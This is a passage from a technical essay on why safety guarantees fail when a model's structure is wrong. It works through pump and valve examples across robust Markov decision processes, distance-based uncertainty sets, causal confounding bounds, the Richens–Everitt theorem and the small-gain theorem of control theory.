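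Grand-Clément proves a closely related theorem for discounted rewards. In it, an opponent sees the whole history, the current state and the latest action, then picks the worst distribution from $U_{s,a}$. If the policy considers only the current state, this opponent can do no more damage than one who must pick a single distribution for each state and action and keep it forever. The ordinary rectangular worst case for such a policy therefore already covers a world whose probabilities shift with its history, as long as they stay within these sets.

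Nobody can check the condition separately for every history, but it holds for all of them if $U_{s,a}$ is convex and contains $p(\cdot \mid s, a, z)$ for every value of $z$, because the set then also contains all averages of these distributions. The modeller therefore needs to know how far the hidden variable can move the probabilities, but not what the variable is or how often it changes.

### The condition fails for the pumps

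Suppose a Markov decision process models the pumps, with the engineers checking one and then the other. The rectangular set gives the second pump a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.03 whether or not the first has failed, so the worst-case probability that both fail is again 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009.

But if the first pump has failed, the oil is probably contaminated. The probability of contamination rises from 0.02 to 0.01/0.0198, or about 0.505. The second pump then fails with probability

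$$0.505 \times 0.5 + 0.495 \times 0.01 \approx 0.26.$$

This is far outside the interval, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the rectangular set fails as the box did. Its interval describes the average shift, but the condition concerns shifts in which something has already gone wrong.

An engineer could repair the set by widening one interval. If the second pump's failure probability can be as high as 0.5 once the first has failed, the worst case is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. This repair is sound, and the engineer doesn't need to know about the oil tank, but must suspect that something might link the two failures and guess how strong the link could be. However, the guess must hold after every history. If a third pump backed up the other two, its failure probability after two failures would be 0.49.

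The engineers' records may not give the right figure either. If operators could see the oil and ran the pumps only when it looked clean, this confounding would make the recorded frequencies understate the risk under a policy that can't see the oil. Control engineers often take another approach and bound how much hidden dynamics can amplify a signal.

### Unknowns that stay fixed or move together

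A non-rectangular set contains fewer worlds, so it gives tighter bounds, but a world with a hidden variable can more easily fall outside it. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, A and B. At each step the process goes to A with probability $\lambda$ and to B with probability $1 - \lambda$, whichever state it was in. The process starts in A and earns a reward whenever the state stays the same.

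Suppose the modeller assumes that $\lambda$ is unknown but constant. After the first step, the chance of staying put is $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, which is at least 1/2, so the modeller can guarantee a reward at least half the time on average. But if a hidden variable switches $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on alternate steps, the state changes every time and the system never receives a reward. $\lambda$ is within its permitted range at each step, and only the assumption that it stays constant is wrong. The rectangular version of the set lets $\lambda$ differ between A and B, and correctly gives a worst case of zero.

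Policies that learn have a similar problem. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the system repeatedly chooses between two actions. In each round, one leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but which is which is unknown in advance. A policy can choose at random in the first round, learn from the result which action was good, and take that action from then on. If the arrangement is permanent, the policy reaches the good state every time after the first. If a hidden variable reverses the arrangement after the first round, it reaches the bad state every time after the first. When the arrangement may change at any round, the best guarantee is reaching the good state half the time, by choosing at random in every round.

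This matters for advanced AI systems, which usually adapt to what they observe. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows policies that learn, and the induction proof still works for them if the verifier computes the bound separately for each history, taking the worst case afresh each time. A bound that assumes the world stays the same while the policy learns is valid only if that assumption is true.

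Researchers have also built sets between these extremes. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes one for modellers who believe that transition probabilities are related across some states but not others. Another family, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many states can depart from the nominal model. If at most one of the two pumps can depart from a nominal rate of 0.02, the bound falls to 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006. This limit is reasonable when departures have separate causes, but contaminated oil makes both pumps depart at once, so the new bound understates the risk even more than the original 0.0009.

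### Balls around a nominal distribution

A *ball* of radius $r$ is an uncertainty set that contains every distribution $Q$ within distance $r$ of a nominal distribution $\hat P$. The structural errors it includes depend heavily on the distance measure.

One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the previous section used to measure how far a model is from the truth. The ball contains every $Q$ with

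$$D(Q \,\|\, \hat P) = \sum_y Q(y) \log \frac{Q(y)}{\hat P(y)} \le r.$$

If $\hat P(y) = 0$ for some outcome $y$ and $Q(y) > 0$, the sum is infinite, so $Q$ is outside the ball however large $r$ is. The ball therefore excludes every world in which an outcome to which $\hat P$ assigns probability zero can happen.

Obłój and Wiesel regard this as a serious restriction, especially when $\hat P$ is the record of past observations. Suppose a valve jammed 50 times in 1,000 shifts and never burst. Even if the modeller listed "burst" as a possible outcome, every distribution in the ball gives it probability zero, whatever the radius, because its recorded frequency is zero. A verifier could then correctly prove that the valve never bursts in any world in the set. The physicists who treated lithium-7 as inert before Castle Bravo made a similar mistake.

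If the modeller instead limits $D(\hat P \,\|\, Q)$, reversing the order of the two distributions, an outcome with nominal probability zero can have a true probability of up to $1 - e^{-r}$, or about 1% for a radius of $r = 0.01$.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

$$TV(Q, \hat P) = \max_H |Q(H) - \hat P(H)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |Q(y) - \hat P(y)|.$$

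A total-variation ball can include distributions that give positive probability to outcomes the nominal model gives zero. Moving a share $r$ of the probability from the recorded outcomes to a burst gives a distribution at distance exactly $r$. But over a ball of radius $r$, the worst-case probability of any harm $H$ is $\hat P(H) + r$ (or 1, if that is smaller), so the bound can never be below $r$. Certifying a risk of one in a million therefore requires a nominal model that is accurate to within $10^{-6}$ in total variation.

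*Wasserstein distance* also takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand. The simplest version, with order $p = 1$, is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. In general,

$$W_p(Q, \hat P) = \Big(\min E\big[|X - Y|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $X$ follows $\hat P$, $Y$ follows $Q$, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. Obłój and Wiesel chose this distance partly because its balls include distributions that give positive probability to outcomes the nominal model rules out.

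The maximum probability of such an outcome depends on its distance from the outcomes the nominal model predicts. Suppose the nominal model puts the pressure in a pipe between 2 and 4 bar, the pipe bursts at 9 bar, and the ball's radius is 0.1 bar. Probability has to move at least 5 bar to reach the bursting point, so with $p = 1$ the ball permits a burst probability of at most 0.1/5 = 0.02. With $p = 2$ the limit is $(0.1/5)^2 = 0.0004$. If $p$ is infinite, no probability can move more than 0.1 bar, so the ball excludes a burst. Obłój and Wiesel treat $p$ as part of an investor's preferences, with lower values for investors more averse to ambiguity. In a safety guarantee, the choice of $p$ is a claim about how far reality can depart from the model, and it has to be justified.

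Like any set of distributions over a fixed list of outcomes, these balls cannot add one that the modeller never listed.

### Balls for the two pumps

According to Grand-Clément, applications of robust Markov decision processes typically use a separate ball for each state, which makes the uncertainty set rectangular. After the first pump fails, the second pump's true failure probability is 0.26, while the nominal value is 0.02, so a total-variation ball for that state needs a radius of at least 0.24 to contain the true distribution.

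An engineer can instead draw one ball around the nominal joint distribution of both pumps. The nominal model, with independent rates of 0.02, gives a probability of 0.0004 that both fail. The true joint distribution is 0.0098 away in total variation, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal one is 0.0096. These distances are small because the first pump rarely fails, so even a large error about what happens after it fails adds little to either distance. A Kullback–Leibler ball just large enough to contain the true distribution would give an upper bound of 0.0056 on the probability that both fail, close to the true value of 0.0051.

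But an engineer who hasn't heard of the oil tank doesn't know that this is the right radius. A natural choice is the smallest radius that includes every pair of independent pumps with rates between 0.01 and 0.03. For the Kullback–Leibler ball this is 0.0062, which is too small, and the resulting bound of 0.0043 is below the true risk. The corresponding total-variation ball has a radius of 0.0197 and contains the true world. The Wasserstein ball with $p = 1$ and a radius of 0.02 also contains it, if the distance between two outcomes is the number of pumps whose condition differs. This was luck, because both balls would miss the true world if the pumps always failed together, in 3% of shifts.

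A much simpler set constrains only each pump's failure rate and leaves open how the failures are related. The pumps can't fail together more often than either one fails, so the bound is 0.03. This bound holds for any dependence between the pumps, as long as the separate rates are right. However, it is 33 times the original bound, and a third pump would not lower it. More general credal sets can also leave parts of the world unconstrained in this way.

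| Uncertainty set | Bound on both pumps failing | Contains the true world? |
|---|---|---|
| Circle inside the box, independent failures | 0.00073 | No |
| Box, independent failures | 0.0009 | No |
| Rectangular, 0.01 to 0.03 after every history | 0.0009 | No |
| Joint Kullback–Leibler ball, radius 0.0062 | 0.0043 | No |
| Rectangular, up to 0.5 after a first failure | 0.015 | Yes |
| Joint total-variation ball, radius 0.0197 | 0.0201 | Yes |
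| Joint Wasserstein ball, radius 0.02 | 0.0204 | Yes |
| Separate rates only | 0.03 | Yes |

The true probability is 0.0051. All eight sets are consistent with the same facts about each pump on its own, but their bounds differ by a factor of about 40. Most of that difference comes from how much independence each set assumes, and the correct amount cannot be determined from the records of the separate pumps.

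### Radii estimated from data

Modellers often defend the size of an uncertainty set by pointing to the data behind it. If the set contains the true transition probabilities with 95% confidence, the guarantee should hold with 95% confidence too. Grand-Clément states this precisely. Let $P^0$ be the true transition probabilities, $\mathcal{P}$ the set built from the data, and $z^*$ the best worst-case reward that any policy can guarantee over $\mathcal{P}$. A policy that achieves this optimum then earns at least $z^*$ in the true world with probability at least

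$$\Pr(P^0 \in \mathcal{P}).$$

The result assumes that the data come from one fixed $P^0$. If a hidden variable changes the probabilities over time, there may be no such $P^0$, in which case the confidence level is meaningless.

Eisenhauer and colleagues acknowledge making the corresponding assumption. They follow a proposal by the economist Charles Manski and treat the estimated confidence set "as-if it is correct". This is better than treating a single estimate as correct, but the confidence level still depends on the model that produced it.

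For the pumps, more data of the same kind makes the guarantee worse. Suppose the engineers have separate records of 10,000 shifts for each pump, and the oil varies independently from shift to shift. The 95% interval for each rate runs from about 0.017 to 0.0225. This interval is correct, but the bound that assumes independence falls from 0.0009 to 0.0005, which is about a tenth of the true risk.

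If the oil stays contaminated for long periods, even the interval for a single pump can be wrong. Suppose contamination affects 2% of years and lasts the whole year, and the plant runs 1,000 shifts a year. Five years of records have a 90% chance of containing no contaminated year. The engineers would then see a failure rate of about 0.01 and calculate a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.013, because the formula treats the 5,000 shifts as independent. In a contaminated year, each pump fails in half of all shifts, and both fail in a quarter of them. Even the set that constrains only the separate rates would not protect against this, since its bound would be 0.013.

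Joint records help when the hidden variable changes often. If contamination varies from shift to shift, both pumps would fail in about 51 of 10,000 shifts, compared with about 4 if the failures were independent. An engineer who logged the pumps together would notice the difference. But a system with 20 components has more than a million possible combinations of failures, and most of them will never appear in any log.

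## Wrong causal structure

The engineers could have discovered the contaminated oil by logging both pumps together. Joint logging would not reveal some other hidden variables, because they influenced the people whose actions produced the log.

Suppose operators decide in each shift whether to open a valve. In 20% of shifts the valve has a fault, which the log does not record. Opening it causes harm with probability 0.01 if there is no fault and 0.5 if there is. Experienced operators can usually hear the fault, so they open a sound valve 90% of the time and a faulty one only 5% of the time. They therefore open the valve in

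$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73$$

of all shifts, and opening it leads to harm in

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.0122$$

of them. The harm rate after an opening is 0.0122/0.73, or about 0.0167.

An AI system that can't hear the fault now takes over and opens the valve in every shift. Its harm rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.108,$$

more than six times the rate in the log. After 1,000 logged openings, the usual 95% interval for the harm rate runs from about 0.009 to 0.025. After 100,000 it runs from 0.0159 to 0.0175. Neither contains 0.108, and with more data the interval closes on 0.0167. It correctly describes how often harm follows when these operators open the valve, but the guarantee needs to cover what happens when something else does.

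A policy that opened the valve at random in 73% of shifts, as often as the operators, would cause harm in 7.9% of shifts, compared with 1.2% for the operators. How often the system opens the valve is therefore not the main problem.

### Interventions and confounders

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines an *intervention* as an external change to the process that generates the data. The simplest kind, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable $X$ to a value $x$ regardless of its usual causes. The fault is a *confounder* because it influences both the action and the outcome.

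A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the valve, arrows run from the fault $f$ to the action $a$, and from both of them to harm $h$. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

$$P(f, a, h) = P(f)\,P(a \mid f)\,P(h \mid f, a).$$

An intervention on the action deletes the factor $P(a \mid f)$, because the operators' habits no longer determine what happens to the valve:

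$$P(f, h \mid do(\text{open})) = P(f)\,P(h \mid f, \text{open}).$$

Adding the fault and no-fault cases gives 0.108. An estimate based only on the logged openings is instead affected by the operators' habits. Only 1.4% of those openings involved a faulty valve, while 20% of all shifts have one.

If the log recorded the fault, an engineer could calculate the true rate, 0.108, from it without any experiment. Opening the valve at random for a while would also reveal the rate, but it would cause the harm the guarantee is supposed to prevent.

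### Bounds without assumptions about the fault

The log still gives some information about the effect of always opening the valve. Charles Manski, whose advice on confidence sets appears in the previous section, developed a method for such cases around 1990. Economists call it *partial identification* because the data narrow a quantity to a range instead of a single value.

Divide the shifts into those in which the operators opened the valve and those in which they kept it closed. Let $r$ be the share of closed shifts in which opening would have caused harm. Then

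$$P(\text{harm} \mid do(\text{open})) = P(\text{open and harm}) + P(\text{closed}) \times r = 0.0122 + 0.27\,r.$$

Nobody observed what would have happened if the valve had been open in the closed shifts, so $r$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The harm rate of a policy that always opens the valve is therefore between 0.0122 and 0.2822. The true value of $r$ is about 0.355, since most of the closed shifts had a fault, and this gives a harm rate of 0.108.

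More data of the same kind would fix the two ends of the range more precisely but would not bring them closer together. The range is 0.27 wide, which is the share of shifts in which the operators kept the valve closed. If the highest acceptable harm rate were 0.05, the log would not be enough to certify the policy or rule it out, but someone relying on the interval around 0.0167 would wrongly certify it.

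As with the pumps, a bound for an average shift can fail once something has gone wrong. If the fault persists from one shift to the next, the opening after a harmful one causes harm with probability 0.46, which is above the bound of 0.2822.

### Limits on the strength of confounding

The no-assumption range allows for operators who had perfect foresight and kept the valve closed exactly when opening it would have caused harm. An analyst who finds this implausible can use a *sensitivity model*, which has a parameter that limits how much the operators knew. The most common one is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006.

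Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the operators take an action given the recorded information $x$, and $e(x, u)$ the probability given the hidden variable $u$ as well. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e(x)}{1 - e(x)} \cdot \frac{1 - e(x, u)}{e(x, u)} \le \Gamma$$

for some $\Gamma \ge 1$. In words, knowing the hidden variable changes the odds of the action by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding.

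For the valve, let $u$ be whether opening it would cause harm. By Bayes' rule, $\Gamma$ then limits how much more common harm would have been in the closed shifts than it was in the open ones, so $r$ is at most $0.0167\,\Gamma$ and at least $0.0167/\Gamma$. (A second constraint takes over once $\Gamma$ exceeds about 59.) Substituting these into the formula above gives

$$0.0122 + \frac{0.0045}{\Gamma} \;\le\; P(\text{harm} \mid do(\text{open})) \;\le\; 0.0122 + 0.0045\,\Gamma.$$

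| $\Gamma$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Contains 0.108? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | No |
| 1.2 | 0.0160 | 0.0176 | No |
| 2 | 0.0145 | 0.0212 | No |
| 10 | 0.0127 | 0.0573 | No |
| 21.3 | 0.0124 | 0.1083 | Yes |
| 51.4 | 0.0123 | 0.2441 | Yes |
| No limit | 0.0122 | 0.2822 | Yes |

The range contains the true value only if $\Gamma$ is at least about 21. An engineer who knew how the operators respond to the fault would set $\Gamma$ to 51.4, because a fault cuts the odds of opening by that factor, from 2.7 to 0.053. The resulting bound of 0.244 is only a little better than the bound with no assumptions.

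This is a robust guarantee like those in the previous section. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) proves that the marginal sensitivity model is a special case of taking the worst case over a set of distributions. In the valve example, the set surrounds the unseen outcomes of the closed shifts, so it can contain the effect of acting. A set fitted to the logged harm rate excludes that effect. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same limit to long sequences of decisions.

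### Hormone therapy and stroke treatment

Doctors had a similar problem with hormone replacement therapy. Observational data suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. But in a large American randomised trial, part of the Women's Health Initiative, coronary disease rose so much among women on the therapy that researchers stopped that part of the trial early. One common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better.

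Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, used this history to test a method for learning who should receive treatment. For each candidate policy, the method finds the worst result, compared with treating nobody, under any pattern of hidden confounding that $\Gamma$ allows. It then picks the policy whose worst result is best. They trained the method on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated the learned policies on 13,594 women from the trial, which had assigned the therapy at random.

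The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an invented bonus for treatment, representing its other benefits. With a bonus of 0.93 points, two standard methods that ignore hidden confounding learned policies that did worse than treating nobody. The robust method's results depended on $\Gamma$. At 1.05 its policy was 0.24 points worse than treating nobody, at about 1.2 it was 0.47 points better, and at about 1.3 it was no better. At large values of $\Gamma$ the method treated nobody. When the bonus was big enough that nearly everyone should have been treated, the robust method was too conservative and did worse than the standard ones.

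Kallus and Zhou prove that, apart from sampling error, the method does no worse than the baseline if the uncertainty set is well specified. This requires the analyst to choose $\Gamma$, which the data can't reveal. They suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn to see how much it changes the odds of treatment. Apart from age and a few others, most variables in the hormone data changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. They argue that if no hidden variable matters as much as age, the analyst should choose $\Gamma$ to guard against effects of about that size.

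This is a reasonable starting point, but the hidden variable may not resemble the recorded ones. In the valve example, operators listen for the fault because it is dangerous, so the fault affects their decisions far more than any variable engineers are likely to have logged. A $\Gamma$ of 1.2 would give an upper bound of 0.0176.

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, improved the method with a formula for the tightest bound that a given $\Gamma$ permits. They first tested it on simulated data with a known strength of confounding. These are the average losses of the learned policies compared with choosing treatments at random, so lower is better:

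| True $\Gamma$ | Standard method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.31 | −1.21 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.89 |
| 10 | −0.06 | −0.16 | −0.64 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.30 |

When confounding is weak, ignoring it works best. As it gets stronger, the standard method soon does little better than random choice. However, both robust methods used the true $\Gamma$, which nobody would know in practice. In a separate test where the true $\Gamma$ was 7, the new method still beat a standard one with $\Gamma$ set as high as 100.

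For a more realistic test, Hess and colleagues used a randomised trial of aspirin and heparin for stroke. They created confounding by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removing blood pressure from the data. With $\Gamma$ set to 24, their method found the best treatment policy of those they compared, but it did poorly at very small values. The value that suited the hormone data was far lower, at 1.2. In both cases, the researchers could tell which value worked only because they could check the results against a randomised trial.

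### Uncertainty about the causal graph

A modeller can consider several causal graphs instead of limiting the strength of a hidden influence. For the vibrating pipe from the second section, suppose vibration and a jam occur together in 8% of shifts, vibration alone in 12%, a jam alone in 2% and neither in 78%. If vibration causes jams, damping the pipe lowers the risk of a jam from 0.10 to 0.02/0.80 = 0.025. If a sticking valve causes the vibration, damping leaves the risk at 0.10.

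Both graphs can reproduce all four frequencies exactly, so no amount of logging can show which is correct. Richens and Everitt point out that the direction of an arrow between two variables generally cannot be identified from their joint distribution without further assumptions.

If a Bayesian modeller gives each graph a prior probability of 50%, and the priors for the parameters treat the graphs alike, the posterior stays at 50% however long the log gets. The average risk after damping is then 0.0625, which is too low if the valve causes the vibration. Taking the worst case over both graphs gives 0.10, an upper bound that holds under either. The worst case is the better choice for a safety guarantee here, because the average depends on a prior that the data can never correct.

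Listing graphs becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, and ten allow more than $4 \times 10^{18}$. A more serious limitation is that a list of graphs covers wrong links only among the variables it includes. For example, the valve has three possible graphs containing only "open" and "harm", and we assume that harm occurs only after an opening. A policy that always opens has a harm rate of 0.0167 if opening causes harm, and 0.0122 if the arrow runs the other way. The graph with no arrow contradicts the log. The worst case over all three is 0.0167, so the complete set of graphs is no better than the original interval.

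A modeller can allow for unlisted variables by adding a hidden common cause to the graph without saying what it is. If nothing restricts how this variable behaves, the result is Manski's range again, from 0.0122 to 0.2822. For the pipe, the risk after damping could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.22, so damping might make jams more common. To narrow the range, the modeller has to restrict the hidden variable, and the justification has to come from outside the log.

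*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) deals with a milder kind of uncertainty. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only part of the state. Here the agent is also unsure which conditions it is operating in, and the paper models each possible change of conditions as an intervention on a single causal graph. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the conditions, which the paper shows preserves the mathematical structure that standard POMDP planning algorithms rely on. Such an agent could cope with a fault becoming more common, provided the graph includes that fault.

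### The Richens–Everitt theorem

Dalrymple and colleagues argued that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. Richens and Everitt gave this argument some support by proving that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

Let $\sigma$ be a change to the environment, $\pi_\sigma$ the agent's policy after that change, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best possible one. The agent's *regret* is at most $\delta$ if, for every $\sigma$ in some set $\Sigma$,

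$$E[\text{utility under } \pi_\sigma] \ge E[\text{utility under } \pi^*_\sigma] - \delta.$$

If $\delta = 0$, an observer who knows the agent's policy for every $\sigma$ can work out the exact causal graph and probabilities for all variables that influence the utility. If $\delta$ is small, the errors in the observer's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

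For example, suppose an agent decides each shift whether to insure against a jam. Insurance costs 1 unit and an uninsured jam costs 5, so the agent should insure if the probability of a jam is above 0.2. The observer tells the agent that someone will force the pipe to vibrate. If vibration causes jams, the probability of a jam rises to 0.08/0.20 = 0.4 and the agent insures. If vibration is only a symptom of jams, the probability stays at 0.1 and the agent doesn't insure. The observer can therefore infer the direction of causation from the agent's choice.

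The observer can also recover $p$, the agent's probability of a jam when the pipe is forced to vibrate. Suppose the agent does insure. The observer now tells the agent that with probability $q$ someone will prevent jams altogether, and otherwise someone will force the pipe to vibrate. The jam probability is $(1-q) \times 0.4$, so the agent stops insuring when $q$ reaches 0.5. The observer sees the switch at 0.5 and solves $(1 - 0.5)\,p = 0.2$ to get $p = 0.4$. The proof repeats this kind of step, starting with the direct causes of the utility and working back to more distant ones.

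The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The list of variables includes every common cause of the variables on it. The agent does not have to observe them all.
- The agent has low regret under all *local interventions* on these variables and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, for example by fixing it, shifting it or reversing it.
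- The agent's decision affects the utility directly, but not through other variables. Insurance satisfies this because it doesn't affect whether the valve jams.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise the agent could do well without learning them.

Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

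The third assumption excludes most uses of AI agents, which affect the world to achieve something. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this assumption and also applied their results to POMDPs.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many goals, rather than agents that can cope with many changes to the environment. It shows that an observer of such an agent can recover the probabilities of moving between states. But those probabilities may not determine whether one part of the state causes another, so a verifier who took a world model from the agent could still have the causal links wrong.

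### Missing variables and the theorem

The theorem implies that an agent that is robust to changes in the valve fault must have learned how the fault leads to harm, even if the agent does not observe it. But testers can't check for this robustness if they have never heard of the fault, because they would have to change how often it occurs, or make it appear and disappear. An agent that passes every test on the listed variables may therefore not have learned anything about the fault.

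In a related criticism, the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* argues that the theorem is about behaviour, and that the causal model an observer reconstructs need not exist inside the agent. The reconstruction also covers only the variables the observer chose to ask about, so an engineer who asked only about opening and harm would not learn of the fault even if the agent knew about it. The post adds that the theorem assumes the agent has direct knowledge of each intervention, while a real agent has to detect changes through its sensors.

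Richens and Everitt say that their theorem does not cover changes that add new variables to the environment. They also note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. The valve log, for example, is equally consistent with a world where always opening the valve causes harm in 1.2% of shifts and one where it causes harm in 28%. If opening is worthwhile only when the harm rate is below 5%, the right policy is to open the valve in the first world and keep it closed in the second. No amount of training on the log can produce an agent that does well in both worlds without further information about which one it is in.

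## Unmodelled dynamics in control theory

Control engineers routinely give guarantees for machines whose models they know are incomplete. A model of an aircraft may leave out the bending of its wings, and a model of a cooling system may leave out the time a valve takes to open. Engineers call these omissions *unmodelled dynamics*, and they are structural errors. An engineer can prove that the machine stays stable without knowing what the model lacks, by bounding how strongly the missing part can respond to a signal.

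### Structured and unstructured uncertainty

*Structured uncertainty* has a known form but unknown values, so it covers parameter errors. For example, an engineer may know the equations of a robot arm but not the weight of the object it will lift. *Unstructured uncertainty* covers unknown dynamics of any form, with a limit on their gain. The names are awkward here because structural errors fall under "unstructured" uncertainty.

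The *gain* of a stable linear system is the largest factor by which it amplifies a sine wave of any frequency. Engineers describe such a system by its *transfer function* $G(s)$. Setting $s = j\omega$, where $j$ is the square root of −1, gives a complex number for each frequency $\omega$. Its size is the amplification at that frequency, and its angle is the shift in timing. The gain is therefore

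$$\|G\|_\infty = \max_\omega |G(j\omega)|.$$

For systems with several inputs and outputs, Schuster's *Multivariable Robust Control* (2023) defines unstructured uncertainty as allowing every complex matrix up to a given size at each frequency. This set includes some causal links that the model omits. For example, a lecture from NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) considers a simplified spinning satellite with two control channels. The unstructured set allows a command in one channel to affect the other, even though the nominal model keeps the commands separate. The satellite's controller withstands every such error only if the error's gain is below 0.0995, or about 10%.

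### The small-gain theorem

Suppose a system consists of two parts that feed each other. One part, $M$, is known and contains the model and its controller. The other, $\Delta$, is the unknown remainder. The *small-gain theorem* states that if both parts are stable and

$$\|M\|_\infty \, \|\Delta\|_\infty < 1,$$

the whole loop is stable. Chen, Ghai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, credit it to a 1966 paper by George Zames.

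The reason is that a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop. If the two gains multiply to $g$, a disturbance of size 1 returns with size at most $g$, then $g^2$, and so on. The total is at most $1 + g + g^2 + \dots = 1/(1-g)$, which is 2 when $g$ is 0.5. This argument uses only the stability and gain of $\Delta$, so $\Delta$ may contain any number of hidden variables. Its output may also depend on past inputs, much as a large enough rectangular set allows probabilities that depend on history.

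The limit is also exact, because if the gain of $M$ is above $1/m$, some stable $\Delta$ with gain below $m$ makes the loop unstable. NASA's lecture shows how to construct one. The method is to find a frequency at which the gain of $M$ is above $1/m$, then choose a $\Delta$ that returns a wave of that frequency at its original size and exactly in step. Engineers can put this worst-case $\Delta$ into a detailed simulation to see its effect.

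An engineer who knows more about the error may be able to prove more. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* notes that the theorem does not use any special structure in the uncertainty set. The theorem may therefore fail to show that a stable system is stable.

### The test for relative error

The most useful version of the theorem concerns relative error. Let $G$ be the transfer function of the nominal model and $K$ that of the controller. The true plant, meaning the system under control, is $G(1+E)$, where $E$ is the relative error at each frequency. The *closed-loop response* is

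$$T = \frac{GK}{1+GK}.$$

It gives the size of the output relative to the command. The loop is on the edge of instability if $1 + GK(1+E)$ is zero at some frequency, and this expression factors as

$$1 + GK(1+E) = (1+GK)(1+TE).$$

The first factor is never zero if the controller stabilises the nominal model. The second can't be zero if

$$|T(j\omega)| \, |E(j\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega.$$

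This is the *multiplicative-error test*. If the closed-loop response peaks at 1.25, the loop tolerates any stable relative error that stays below 1/1.25, or 80%, at every frequency, regardless of the error's internal structure or order (the number of hidden variables it contains).

In the plant $dx/dt = ax + u$, $x$ is a deviation that the controller should bring back to zero and $u$ is the control. If $a$ is positive, the deviation grows without control. With $u = -kx$, the response $T = k/(s - a + k)$ peaks at $k/(k-a)$, which is 1.25 for $a = 1$ and $k = 5$. The test's limit on relative error is therefore $1/1.25$, or 80%. An actuator that delivers only 20% of the commanded effort has exactly this error. The plant then follows $dx/dt = x - 0.2 \times 5x = 0$, so the deviation stops shrinking.

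The permitted error usually varies with frequency. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, notes that nominal models are commonly accurate for slow signals and less accurate for fast ones. This makes robustness harder to guarantee for controllers that react quickly. In another NASA example, the model's error is 10% at low frequencies and rises at higher ones. A controller that responds to signals up to about 6 radians per second could withstand 3.3 times the assumed error. One that responds up to 30 radians per second is comfortably stable on the nominal model but fails the robustness test, because an error only 70% of the permitted size is enough to make it oscillate forever.

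### Robustness to parameters can harm robustness to structure

Suppose the engineer knows only that $a$ in the plant above is between 0 and 1. In the model, the loop is stable whenever $k$ is greater than $a$. A cautious engineer might choose $k = 12$, which keeps the model stable even if $a$ is almost 12 times its supposed maximum.

Now add two actuator lags that the model leaves out. The command passes through two stages, each of which takes about 0.2 seconds to catch up with its input, so the plant receives $u/(0.2s+1)^2$ instead of $u$. For slow signals this makes almost no difference. The motion of the full loop is a sum of terms $e^{st}$, where $s$ solves

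$$(s-a)(0.2s+1)^2 + k = 0.$$

Multiplying out gives

$$0.04s^3 + (0.4 - 0.04a)s^2 + (1-0.4a)s + (k-a) = 0.$$

The loop is stable if every solution has a negative real part. By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a cubic has this property if and only if all its coefficients are positive (or all negative) and the product of the middle two exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means $k > a$, $a < 2.5$ and, after dividing both products by 0.2,

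$$(2 - 0.2a)(1 - 0.4a) > 0.2(k - a).$$

This is the same as $k < 10 - 4a + 0.4a^2$. The upper limit on $k$ is 10 if $a = 0$ and 6.4 if $a = 1$, so $k = 12$ is unstable for every $a$ in the range. With $k = 12$, the deviation swings back and forth about once every 1.2 seconds. It doubles in size every 3.7 seconds if $a = 0$ and every 1.2 seconds if $a = 1$, because the strong correction arrives after the deviation has changed sign and pushes it further out.

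| Control strength $k$ | Model is stable if $a$ is below | Loop with lags is stable if $a$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | −0.48 |

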